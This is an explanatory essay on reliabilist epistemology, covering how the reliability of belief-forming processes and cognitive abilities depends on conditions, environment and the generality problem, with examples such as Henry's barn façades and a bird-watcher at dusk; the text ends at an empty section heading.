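# Is a Cognitive Ability Reliable Only Relative to Its Circumstances?

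## What reliability is and why conditions enter into it

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on the reliability of the process or ability that produced it. A woman who believes it is raining because she looked out of the window has formed her belief well, since looking out of windows mostly gives people the truth about the weather. If she believes it because she wants an excuse to stay indoors, she has formed it badly, even if it is raining. Reliability is the tendency of a process or ability to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, and philosophers usually express it as the proportion of the resulting beliefs that are true. A belief-forming process is whatever takes a thinker from an input to a belief, such as seeing, remembering, inferring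 or trusting an instrument.

A proportion has to be taken over some set of cases. Looking out of the window to check for rain works less well at night, and even less well where a neighbour's sprinkler wets the glass. So "Looking out of the window is reliable" seems incomplete without a place and time. How much this matters depends on what reliabilists mean by reliability.

### From Ramsey to Goldman

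In *Knowledge*, a short note written in 1929 and published posthumously in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey counted a belief as knowledge if it is true, the believer is certain of it, and a reliable process led to it. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds a fuller version of this view in Ramsey's 1926 paper on probability. Ramsey thought that human minds work by habit. A single opinion can ultimately be praised or blamed only for being true or false, but a habit can be judged by how often it leads to the truth, and the opinions it produces can be judged accordingly. His example is a man who concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees a yellow one. Ramsey held that the man's confidence should match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He treated memory the same way, holding that the trust a particular feeling of remembering deserves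 depends on how often the event really took place when that feeling occurs.

Tang points out that most yellow toadstools might be unwholesome while the man notices only the few harmless ones. His habit of judging yellow toadstools unwholesome would then be usually right across all yellow toadstools but wrong about the ones he sees. So even in this example, one of the earliest in the literature, whether the habit is reliable depends on which toadstools we count.

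In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). A thermometer doesn't need reasons for its reading, as long as the reading matches the temperature. The match holds only within limits, so a clinical thermometer that is accurate to a tenth of a degree in a patient's mouth is useless in an oven.

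Armstrong was trying to explain knowledge, while the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) applied the idea to justification. His paper *What Is Justified Belief?* is the source of process reliabilism, the version that most later writers discuss. Goldman wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using "good grounds" or any other term that would need the same explanation. He argued that theories cannot succeed if they ignore how a belief came about. Suppose that Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. Such a truth could not have been false, so Nelson could not have been wrong, but nobody would call his belief justified, because of the way he reached it. Goldman then compared causes of belief that people ordinarily regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with ordinary perception, memory,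 good reasoning and introspection. The bad ones produce error a large part of the time, while the good ones produce beliefs that are generally true. He proposed that how justified a belief is depends on how reliable the process behind it is.

Inference and memory needed separate treatment. Good reasoning from false premises will often lead to a false conclusion, and it would be unfair to blame the reasoning for that. Goldman therefore required only that such processes be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. With this small amendment, the reliability of these processes already depends on how they perform under a favourable condition, namely true inputs.

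### The truth ratio

The truth ratio of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague on this point. He did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the threshold above one half, and presumably well above.

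Only a repeatable kind of process can have such a ratio. One glance at one bird yields a true belief or a false one, and there is nothing there to take 80 per cent of. A single belief thus gets its standing from a class of cases beyond itself, and someone has to say which class. (How broadly to draw the kind of process is a notorious difficulty in its own right, the generality problem.)

"Tendency" also has two readings. On the frequency reading, the ratio covers only the beliefs that the process actually produces in the long run. On the propensity reading, it also covers the beliefs that the process would produce in cases that never arise. For example, a ship's crew might have a depth gauge whose needle sticks in cold water, use it three times, always in warm water, get the right depth each time, and then lose it overboard. Forming beliefs from this gauge is perfectly reliable on the frequency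 reading but much less reliable on the propensity reading, which also counts the false beliefs the crew would have formed in cold water. Goldman declined to choose between the readings. He said that people mostly assume the success they have observed would carry over roughly unchanged both to the long run and to realistic cases that never happen, and on that assumption the choice makes no difference. The assumption can fail when conditions change, as the gauge's success in warm water would not carry over to cold water.

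Both readings require a set of cases. On the frequency reading, the set is whatever cases have actually occurred. On the propensity reading, the theorist has to choose the set, since the merely possible cases include every kind of trick and disaster. Goldman (1976), writing on perceptual knowledge, referred to "relevant" counterfactual situations, and in 1979 he referred to ones that conform closely to the circumstances of the actual world. The epistemologist William Alston used a narrower set. Tang illustrates Alston's account with a belief that there is a cat in a tree, which may be compared with cases in which the viewer stands at a similar distance, has similarly good eyesight and looks in similar light.

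### What the believer need not know

None of this requires the believer to know how reliable she is. Externalism is the view that a belief can be justified, or can amount to knowledge, because of facts the believer is unaware of. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith*, traces this use of the word to Armstrong's 1973 book. The rival view, internalism, is more traditional. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, philosophers since Descartes have mostly thought that a belief is justified only if the believer can produce reasons or evidence for it.

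Two considerations support Goldman's view, and both are hard to dismiss. First, someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten it still seems justified in believing it, even though she couldn't say why she does. Second, animals and young children seem to have justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

The standard objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 described a man named Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman's belief was clearly not justified, despite this reliability. Goldman had already added a clause for a similar case, in which a man's trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that his memories of being seven are spurious, but he goes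 on believing the memories. Goldman denied that these beliefs are justified, because the man has evidence that would make him give them up if he used it properly. But Norman has no contrary evidence, so the clause does not apply to him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later replies. Jack Lyons requires that a belief not based on inference, to be justified, come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, and the story encourages readers to imagine that Norman acquired his power recently. On the other reply, people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable in the actual world, and clairvoyance closely resembles processes on the unreliable list. This second reply explains the verdict on Norman without settling whether it is correct. If, as externalism holds, a thinker can be reliable without knowing it, she can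 also be unaware of the conditions on which her reliability depends, just as the woman at the window may never have heard of the sprinkler.

Some philosophers think process reliabilists assess the wrong thing. Virtue reliabilists assess the thinker rather than the process, and ask whether she reached the truth through her own ability. A cognitive ability is a stable disposition to get the truth about some matter under some conditions, so a run of lucky guesses, however long, is not one. This approach gives credit to the person rather than to a mechanism, but conditions still matter because they are part of the definition of an ability. Ernest Sosa and John Greco, the best-known defenders of the approach, both include conditions in their accounts.

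### One observer in two environments

In Goldman's own example of degrees of justification, how well a belief is justified depends on the conditions in which it was formed. A man believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards than if he caught a brief glimpse from far away, because hasty looks at distant things lead to error more often.

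Let an environment, E, be a population of cases that an ability meets in some place or period, together with their frequencies. Sort the cases into kinds of condition that do not overlap and that between them cover everything in E. Write f₁ for the share of cases in E that are of the first kind and s₁ for the thinker's success rate in cases of that kind, and so on through all n kinds. Her reliability in E is then

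R(E) = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

which is an average of her success rates, weighted by how often each kind of condition comes up.

Suppose a bird-watcher names the species correctly in 95 per cent of her daylight sightings and 60 per cent of her sightings at dusk. On a reserve where nine sightings in ten are in daylight, her overall reliability is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5 per cent. If she moves to a place where only two sightings in ten are in daylight, it falls to 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60, or 67 per cent. Nothing about her has changed, including her accuracy in any given light. If a reliabilist sets the threshold for justification at 80 per cent, her identifications as a whole meet it on the reserve but fall below it in the second place. They would meet it wherever at least 58 sightings in a hundred were in daylight.

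Under the formula, reliability can change in two ways. Practice or better binoculars would raise the success rates, while a move or a change of season would alter the shares. A person who has only the average cannot tell which has happened. Tang describes a related problem with a weather forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on, say, 70 per cent of days, and who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain every day, whether or not it is monsoon season. Over the long run her announcements match the frequency of rain perfectly, but they are of very little use on any particular day.

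The calculation for the second place assumes that the success rates from the first also apply there, which may not be true. If the second place has more species that look alike in poor light, 60 per cent is the wrong figure for dusk there, and dividing the conditions into daylight and dusk was too coarse. The conditions must include which species there are to be seen, as well as light and distance.

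A well-known case about barns, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in connection with Goldman's work of 1976, shows how much reliability can depend on surroundings. Henry, driving through the countryside, points at a barn and correctly tells his son that it is one. But every other "barn" in the area is a façade built to look exactly like a barn from the road. Henry's way of telling barns would hardly ever fail in an ordinary county, but here it would fail nearly every time, even in perfect light and at any distance from which he is likely to look. The usual verdict is that Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn. His belief may still be justified, because process reliabilists judge justification by how well his general way of seeing things works. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these two measures local reliability, which is success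 in scenarios linked to the one at hand, and global reliability, which is success across all or many uses of a process.

Henry's case also shows that talk of inner processes can't always replace talk of conditions. Goldman decided, with some hesitation, that a belief-forming process includes only what happens inside the thinker's nervous system. One could then say that the man who glimpsed the distant goat used a different and worse process from the man who stood 30 yards off. That may work for distance, which makes the viewer's image small and indistinct. But the façades don't affect what happens in Henry's head, which is the same in both counties.

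### Three questions about the bird-watcher

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what it means, because the bird-watcher example raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether her reliability is relative to conditions at all. Someone might deny this by saying that she has a definite ability, naming birds in daylight, that she is 95 per cent reliable at it wherever she goes, and that the 67 per cent is a fact about the second place. The obvious reply is that this description of her ability still includes a condition, daylight.

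Another question is which conditions ought to count. A birdwatcher can agree that her success varies with the light and still think that her failures at dusk should not count against her, since nobody expects to tell warblers apart in the gloom. Goldman suggested a restriction of this kind, counting only environments that no one has purposely arranged to match or conflict with the thinker's beliefs. Such a restriction needs a defence, and a critic may suspect that the theorist chose the conditions to get the answer he wanted.

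The remaining question is how anyone could find out what the conditions are. Light is easy to notice, but her success may also depend on tiredness, or on a regional difference in plumage that she has never heard of. Suppose her log on the reserve records only whether each identification was right, and 91.5 per cent were. Another observer, who does equally well in any light, could have the same figure. Nobody could tell from the logs that, after a move to the second place, the other observer would still be right 91.5 per cent of the time and she would be right only 67 per cent of the time.

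## Cognitive abilities and the conditions in which they work

Someone who denies that the bird-watcher's reliability is relative to conditions will say that she has a definite ability wherever she goes. Virtue reliabilists have worked hardest to work out what such an ability could be. The American philosopher Ernest Sosa started this work in the early 1980s, and his definitions explicitly mention conditions.

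In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, a chapter of his 1991 collection, Sosa defines an intellectual virtue as a competence that would mostly lead a person to the truth about a certain field of propositions, F, when she is in certain conditions, C. Sight and memory count as virtues in this sense. The person's inner nature, I, and her environment, E, explain why she would succeed. Sosa's example is a human being judging colours and shapes. I includes good eyes and a brain in good order, and E is the surface of the earth, within the range of variation that people have met over the centuries. C is seeing the object in good light, at arm's length and with nothing in the way. F includes propositions about whether the object is green or square, but not about whether it is chartreuse or has a thousand sides.

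On this definition, a person can keep an ability while she is outside the environment in which it works. An astronaut asleep in a dark capsule can still tell green from red, because she would most likely be right if she were back on earth and looking at something in good light. Sosa says that only her inner nature could account for this. Different inner natures might give rise to the same ability, just as a ball and a cylinder will both roll down a slope, and Martians might see colours with organs unlike ours. But an inner nature that makes someone good at a task in one environment may not do so in another.

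On John Greco's definition, a person has an ability, relative to an environment and a range of conditions, if she succeeds at a high rate across the nearby possible worlds where she is in that environment and those conditions. (A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the nearby ones differ only slightly from the actual one.) In *How to Be a Reliabilist*, Kelp reports a version of this definition and treats its differences from Sosa's account as minor. They are minor for an archer on a calm day, but they matter a good deal for Henry among the barn façades.

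### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa later divided a competence into three parts, which he calls seat, shape and situation. A review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains them with the example of driving. The seat is the driver's skill, which resides in her brain, nerves and body and which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. The shape is her present state, such as being awake and sober. The situation is what surrounds her, such as a sound road and good weather. Someone who has all three has what Sosa calls the complete competence to drive. Someone who has only the seat is still a good driver in the sense that we can call a friend a good driver while she is asleep on the sofa.

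Archery divides in the same way, into the trained skill, the archer's sobriety and alertness, and the wind and light. Sosa also uses archery to explain how we judge performances. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from competence, and apt if it hits because of that competence. He treats belief as a performance that aims at truth, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief, which is belief that is true because the believer is competent. In 2007 he defined a competence as a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success at least highly likely "in appropriately normal conditions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes him. The definition depends heavily on the word "normal" but doesn't explain it.

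Kelp offers a test for telling conditions of shape from conditions of the situation. If a condition of shape fails, the archer cannot use her way of shooting at all, whereas if a condition of the situation fails, she can still shoot in her usual way but may miss. By this test, being too drunk or too nervous is a failure of shape, and so is being shoved as she releases the arrow, even though the shove comes from outside. If somebody destroys the target just before the arrow arrives, that is a failure of the situation, because she has still exercised her skill. Dusk is also a failure of the situation, because the bird-watcher still identifies birds in her usual way but gets more of them wrong.

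*Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that the conception of ability that Sosa and Greco carry over from practical skills, such as those in sport, does not fit even practical skills. Kelp gives a reason to think this conception needs revising. Suppose a champion archer vows never again to shoot with her right hand, and she is hopeless with her left. If she tried to hit the target now, she would miss, yet she has not lost her ability. Kelp concludes that an ability is relative to a way of doing something as well as to conditions.

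### The pianist without a piano

A concert pianist on a flight with no piano on board can play the piano in one sense but not in another. She keeps what philosophers call a general ability, but she lacks the opportunity to exercise it. In Sosa's terms, the general ability is mostly a matter of seat, and the opportunity is a matter of situation. Shape doesn't fit neatly with either, because a pianist who is merely sleepy keeps her general ability, while one who has had a stroke may not.

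The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities treats them as powers that belong to agents. This fits a general ability well, since a pianist can still have the ability to play when no piano is nearby. A complete competence is harder to describe this way because it also includes external conditions, such as the road and the weather when someone is driving. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso 2021) addresses this difficulty and defends the view that competences are sensitive to context but still intrinsic to the thinker.

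Surroundings can deprive a thinker of the opportunity to use her ability, as a missing piano does to a pianist, or they can let her use it and spoil the result, as a rigged piano does. A pianist without a piano produces no music, and nobody mistakes the silence for a bad performance. But a thinker in bad surroundings usually still forms beliefs, and she can't tell the false ones from the true ones.

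### The argument for relativity

The case for saying that abilities are relative to conditions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No ability succeeds in all conditions.
2. If a person fails outside certain conditions, that does not show that she lacks the ability.
3. So whoever ascribes an ability to a person presupposes some conditions in which she would succeed.

The claim that no ability succeeds everywhere has at least one possible exception. Each of us can grasp that we exist at the moment of thinking so, and Sosa, following Descartes, counts this as an infallible faculty. He also allows that for armchair reflection the relevant environment may be "null". Whether someone can add 17 and 26 in her head, for example, has little to do with the light or the wind. But it does depend on whether she is awake and sober, and even the thought "I exist" requires a conscious thinker. The claim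 is therefore doubtful only if "conditions" covers the thinker's surroundings and excludes her own state.

The premise about failure is plausible for an archer who misses in a gale. But without some limit, it would let anyone claim any ability by blaming every failure on the conditions. Kelp imagines an archer who shoots only when he sees a sculpture by his favourite sculptor, and then fires straight up into the air. The only such sculpture left stands at a shooting range where hidden helpers steer every arrow fired straight up so that it hits the target. He would hit the target every time there, yet he plainly has no skill. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Kelp explains this by the archer's history, since neither learning nor natural selection ever fitted his way of shooting to those conditions. Sosa sets a limit by comparing a person with her group, which is normally humanity.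 She lacks the virtue if, by the group's standards, she is right only rarely, only about a few questions, only in a tiny environment, or only in conditions that hardly ever come up. So failures count against a person when they happen in conditions that people with the ability usually manage.

The conclusion follows if it means that an ascription of an ability is incomplete until someone states the conditions. People say "She can swim" without thinking of water temperature, but they would agree that they didn't mean in icy water. It doesn't follow that a person gains and loses the ability as her circumstances change. Kelp compares abilities with water's disposition to boil at 100°C, which depends on altitude. The statement that water boils at 100°C at sea level is true of all water, including water on a mountain. Similarly, after the bird-watcher leaves the reserve, it is still true that she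 would mostly be right there in daylight, and her defender is entitled to call this a definite ability.

But it helps him less than he might hope. Nobody can write out all the conditions, because nobody knows them all. To judge someone's current belief, a reliabilist also has to say which of that person's many conditional abilities bears on it. Reliabilists disagree about this in the barn case.

### Henry among the façades

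Goldman published the barn case in 1976, having taken it from Carl Ginet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Henry points out the one real barn among the barn façades, and also correctly names a tractor, a combine harvester, a horse and a silo for his son. The locals have faked only the barns, so he can still recognize the other things by sight as reliably as ever.

On Sosa's account, Henry's belief about the barn can count as apt, because he gets it right through his good eyesight, his knowledge of what barns look like and his clear view of this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sosa's parallel with an archer whose shot would have been blown astray by a gust of wind that narrowly missed the range. Her hit is still an achievement, although she might easily have failed, and Sosa holds that a person can likewise know something about which she might easily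 have been wrong. Sosa seems to have changed his mind, since Turri's *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* lists Sosa's 1991 book among the works that denied knowledge in such cases. Sosa has also added a higher grade, the fully apt belief, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as one that the believer guides to aptness by competently judging her own risk of error. One could therefore say that Henry's belief is apt but not fully apt, because he has no idea how great that risk is.

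Greco denies that Henry has the ability relative to this county. In nearly all nearby worlds where Henry drives through it and looks at something barn-like, he is looking at a façade, so his success rate is low. Greco can add that Henry still has the ability relative to ordinary countryside.

Neither Sosa nor Greco thinks anything is wrong with Henry's seat or shape. They disagree about how much of the county belongs to his situation, which is excellent if it is only this barn in this light but terrible if it includes façades half a mile away that he never looks at. Duncan Pritchard, who thinks Henry obviously does not know, raised the case against both of them.

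Turri cites experiments in which most people without philosophical training said that the driver does know, and in similar cases the proportion often exceeded 80 per cent. Kelp doubts that lay verdicts should outrank those of experts. Even so, the verdict that the driver does not know is a weak foundation for a theory of what people ordinarily mean by knowledge, because most people reject it.

### Thinkers who are internally alike

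Henry's inner state is the same in both counties. Sosa had already considered a more extreme case, in which one of us has a double with exactly the same mental life, but a demon deceives the double about nearly everything. Sosa assesses justification relative to an environment, so the double's beliefs are justified relative to our environment but not relative to the demon's.

In *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Twin Earth*, Kallestrup and Pritchard use less drastic pairs to argue that ability alone cannot explain knowledge. A twin earth is an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours, where each of us has a double. Suppose that a woman and her double have the same inner nature and training, and that each looks at a glass of water and correctly believes that it is water. But the double's neighbourhood is full of another liquid that looks and tastes the same, and she could easily have picked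 up a glass of that. It seems that the woman on earth knows what is in her glass, while her double was lucky. If both have the same ability and exercise it equally well, something else must explain the difference. Kallestrup and Pritchard conclude that knowledge requires a separate condition to rule out luck. Another chapter, *Dispositional Robust Virtue Epistemology versus Anti-luck Virtue Epistemology*, uses the same kind of argument against a theory that explains knowledge through the thinker's dispositions.

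A follower of Greco can reply that the two women do not have the same ability because, relative to her neighbourhood, the double lacks the ability to recognise water. The drawback is that an ability then depends partly on what the neighbours keep in their kitchens. A follower of Sosa can instead say that the double knows. The argument rests on the same judgement about luck as the barn case, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that Henry knows.

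### County, state and country

If Henry lacks the ability relative to that place, the size of the place has to be specified. The American philosopher Robert Brandom raised this problem by placing the county within a state and the state within a country. Suppose that real barns are 10 per cent of the barn-like objects in the county, 90 per cent of those in the whole state and 20 per cent of those in the whole country. Henry calls everything that looks like a barn a barn, so his success rate equals the share of real barns. By the 80 per cent threshold used for the bird-watcher, he is unreliable in the county, reliable in the state and unreliable in the country, even though he and the object in front of him are the same in all three cases.

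The figures are consistent, since the county might contain 10 real barns among 100 barn-like objects, the state 9,000 among 10,000, and the country 20,000 among 100,000. If the region is only the field where Henry is standing, he is perfectly reliable. Brandom concluded that the facts about Henry and the barns do not settle whether he is reliable until someone chooses a region.

A state line seems irrelevant to Henry's reliability, since its location has nothing to do with barns. A reliabilist can instead weight the cases by how easily Henry could have met them. In the part of the state outside the county, 8,990 of the 9,900 barn-like objects are real, or about 91 per cent. If one in ten of the barn-like objects on Henry's route is in the county and the rest are elsewhere in the state, his success rate on that route is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 91, or about 83 per cent. If half of them are in the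 county, it is about 50 per cent. This is an improvement because Henry's route, unlike a state line, is a fact about Henry. But it leaves open whether to count this afternoon's drive, the whole holiday or all the driving he will ever do.

Sometimes a person's life does supply a boundary. Kelp describes a remote island where the only mushrooms with a certain look are edible chanterelles. Nearly everywhere else, poisonous jack-o'-lanterns look the same and grow alongside them. The few islanders have never left and never will. When an islander judges by its look that a mushroom is edible, her belief seems justified, even though the same method would do badly elsewhere. The shoreline is a sensible boundary because nobody crosses it. Henry can drive elsewhere, so he has no such boundary. For thinkers who move about, Kelp gives special weight to the conditions in which they learned the ability,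 and Henry presumably learned to recognize barns in ordinary countryside.

Another reply, which Ball (2015) defends in *Virtue in Context*, is that the standards for reliability vary with context, because a community decides what counts as a reliable performance according to its needs and interests. A fire officer who wants Henry to count the barns in the county should care about the 10 per cent, while a state official planning a survey should care about the 90 per cent. Ball's view describes well how people choose whom to rely on, but it also means that whether Henry's belief is justified can depend on who is asking. Many reliabilists would not accept this, because they wanted justification to depend on how Henry formed his belief.

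In Brandom's example, Henry's reliability in each of the three regions is a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinions or interests. Anyone who wants to predict how he will do in a given region needs only the percentage for that region. But this raises a difficulty for a theory that must yield a single verdict on his belief, because the belief belongs to all three regions.

### Abilities that mostly fail

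Turri would avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement that knowledge be reliable. On his view, abilism, knowledge is true belief that manifests the thinker's cognitive ability, and an ability can produce more false beliefs than true ones. He suggests that an ability may only need to do better than chance.

Turri's argument starts from achievements outside epistemology. Children of about twelve months usually fall when they try to walk, but many of their early steps are real achievements. Hockey players fail to score on about nine attempts in ten, but their goals still show great skill. Knowledge is a cognitive achievement, so without a special reason to treat it differently, Turri expects that it too can come from an ability that usually fails. He also reinterprets Goldman's contrast between good and bad causes of belief. Perception and memory are abilities to detect and retain truths,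 while guesswork and wishful thinking are not abilities, so ability explains the contrast just as well as reliability does.

Turri then tested whether ordinary judgements about knowledge follow reliability, in nine experiments with 1,262 participants. In the first, people read about Alvin, who takes a computerised test of his eyesight and reads the result. Some read that 10 per cent of his visual beliefs are true and others that 90 per cent are. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that Alvin knows the result was 4.86 in the 10 per cent version and 5.27 in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 10 per cent version is odd, because if the result is right, Alvin has good reason to doubt that he read it correctly. But later experiments with other stories gave similar results. In one, Carolyn correctly identifies a word that flashes on a screen. Participants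 tended to say that she knew the word if she used an ability, whether it was right 30 or 90 per cent of the time, and to deny it if she guessed. Turri points out that all his cases involve perception or memory, and that people may demand more of inference.

The main objection is that an unreliable ability is not an ability. On the standard virtue reliabilist account, as Kelp reports it, being able to hit a target in certain conditions means that you would probably hit it if you tried in those conditions. On Kelp's own account, which allows for the archer's vow, it means that you would probably hit it if you used a particular way of shooting that learning has fitted to some conditions. Either way, reliability is part of having an ability. A defender of this view can say that the hockey player's real ability is to send the puck where he aims, which he does reliably, and that his low rate of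 goals is due to the goalkeeper. That reply doesn't work for the toddler, who mostly falls even on a flat floor with nobody in her way, so Turri seems to be right about walking.

Turri is less clearly right about belief. A toddler who falls finds out at once and can try again, but someone whose eyesight is wrong nine times in ten usually cannot tell which of her beliefs is the true one. It would be strange to say that she knows that one while advising her not to rely on it. Turri can answer that externalists never required her to be able to tell. But externalists such as Goldman could do without that requirement because the process behind the belief was reliable, and Turri no longer has that reason.

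The question about regions seems to arise for abilism too. Doing better than chance still means having a certain success rate over some set of cases. Henry correctly identifies 10 per cent of the barn-like objects in the county, while someone who tossed a coin to decide between "barn" and "façade" would correctly identify about half. If having an ability requires doing better than chance, Turri can credit Henry with an ability to recognise barns only by counting barns outside the county.

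## How finely a belief-forming process should be described

Moving Henry from one county to another changes the objects he meets but not the way he identifies barns. We can also describe that way of identifying barns differently without moving him. When he points at the barn, he is using his eyes, naming a building from its front, and doing so from a moving car. Each description fits the same event, but each picks out a process with its own success rate. To judge Henry's belief, a reliabilist has to say which rate matters, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

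### One belief, many types

Philosophers distinguish a token, which is a single event at a particular time and place, from a type, which is a repeatable kind that many tokens can belong to. Only types have success rates, and every token belongs to countless types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example that most later writers use. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that one is near the house. She has formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She has also gone from the distinctive look of a maple to the belief that a maple is near, which is more reliable. And because the window pane is a solid obstruction, she has identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually do very badly.

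In 1985, Richard Feldman described two ways of getting the type wrong, in a passage that *How to Think about Reliability* (Alston 1995) quotes at length. He called the first the Single Case Problem. If the type is so narrow that Smith's glance is its only instance, it is perfectly reliable if her belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false. If every type were this narrow, all true beliefs would be justified and no false ones would be. He called the second the No-Distinction Problem. If the type is too broad, it covers beliefs that obviously differ in how justified they are. "Inferring", for instance, includes both careful proofs and hasty generalisations.

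Alston thought that the propensity reading of reliability avoided the first problem, because a type with only one actual instance still has whatever success rate it would have over many. He was right about that, but a description can be so narrow that only successes would ever fit it, however many instances there were.

Conee and Feldman add three requirements for a solution. First, it must be principled. Someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then names the type after each race, has told us nothing about horses. Second, the types it identifies must have degrees of reliability that plausibly match how justified the resulting beliefs are. Third, it must remain reliabilist. A theory could recognise only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, but then the adequacy of the evidence would explain justification, and reliability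 would not. Conee and Feldman don't ask for precision, since "justified" may itself be vague, but they still thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

### Everyday kinds and psychological functions

An obvious answer is to use the kinds that people already have names for, as Goldman did when he contrasted wishful thinking with memory and perception. Conee and Feldman object that a single process belongs to too many of these kinds. Smith, for example, was seeing, identifying a tree and doing something indoors in the daytime. The kinds are also too broad. Seeing includes hasty glances, which can tell someone that there is a tree in the back garden but not how many leaves it has.

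Alston looked for a psychological fact that would settle how finely to describe a belief-forming process. He held that every belief comes from a function, or habit, that takes certain features of experience as input and produces a belief. When someone recognises a maple, her habit may respond to the shape and colour of what she sees but not to how rough the bark looks. This function defines the relevant type of process. This excludes types such as "seeing on a Wednesday", because the day of the week plays no part in how anyone recognises a tree.

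Conee and Feldman reply that many functions remain. Smith's disposition to go from this leaf shape to "maple" is part of a broader disposition to go from leaf shapes to species, and that is part of a still broader one that also uses other cues. Her belief manifests all three. They compare this to a pot of water coming to the boil at sea level, which is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling. None of these descriptions is more physically real than the others.

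Alston could insist on the most specific function, which would give each belief a single type, and he thought most perceptual functions were very specific. But Conee and Feldman have a good counterexample. Smith and Jones both see a leaf edged with tiny notches, in a number that only elm leaves have. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones believes, for no reason, that nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Since hardly anything except an elm would give Jones that count, his most specific type is as reliable as Smith's. A reliabilist can fault Jones only by asking how well his numerology would work on other trees, which requires a broader type.

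### Pairing the belief with its evidence

Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type of process is forming a belief with a particular content based on particular evidence. Goldman's near and distant views of the mountain goat supply different evidence for the same belief, so they belong to different types. The proposal also raises a problem for Conee and Feldman, who, as evidentialists, hold that a justified belief must be based on evidence that supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Comesaña argued that explaining what "based on" means leads to the generality problem or something very like it. So if evidentialists can use the notion without explaining it, reliabilists can too.

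The proposal has a problem with beliefs that could not have been false. Anyone who reasons in the same confused way as Goldman's Nelson ends up believing the same mathematical truth, so Nelson's process type counts as perfectly reliable. Conee and Feldman raised this objection against the most specific functions, but it applies to any type that can produce only one belief.

Multi-type evidential reliabilism, a theory about the reliability that knowledge requires, keeps Comesaña's pairs but requires success at several levels of detail. Nelson's confused reasoning would also have to succeed on similar propositions, and presumably it would not. The theory also covers someone who recognises one shade of red perfectly but gets every other shade wrong. She is reliable about that shade but unreliable about shades in general, so she may not know even when she is right. How similar the other pairs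 must be remains an open question. A theorist who settled it case by case could choose the degree of similarity to fit a verdict already reached.

This kind of treatment may not work at all for some beliefs. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that no type gives the intuitively correct verdict on beliefs that people reach by complex inference to the best explanation. Suppose a detective weighs forty clues. A type defined by those clues is too narrow, because the detective will never meet that set again, and "weighing clues" is too broad, because it covers both good and bad detectives. But people are less certain of their verdicts on the detective than of their verdict on Smith and her maple, so such cases are weaker tests of a theory.

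### Algorithms and their settings

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, takes the basic types of belief-forming process from cognitive psychology. An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and two algorithms can do the same job. Someone can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition, or by the method of partial products taught at school. Psychologists make this kind of distinction when they say that people read a word aloud either by recognising it whole or by converting its letters into sounds. But they divide processes only so finely, since no psychologist thinks that people recognise ukuleles by one visual process and candles by another.

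Types of this kind are still too broad, because a drunk person may reason by the same algorithm as a sober one. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. The relevant type is the complete algorithm and the values of all the parameters that made a difference. So Smith's type is something like recognising objects from a certain kind of retinal stimulus, in a certain light, with her attention distributed in a certain way, rather than vision in general.

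This is the most developed psychological answer, and it avoids several of the earlier difficulties. It leaves Wednesdays out of the description because they don't affect processing, and it separates Jones's numerology from Smith's recognition of elms because the two are different algorithms. It also implies that the bird-watcher uses a different process at dusk than at noon, because the light alters her processing. Some of what looked like relativity to conditions therefore becomes part of the description of the process.

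Describing Henry's processing more finely would not settle whether to count the barns in the county or those in the state. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem, and so do Conee and Feldman.

### The broadest uniform type

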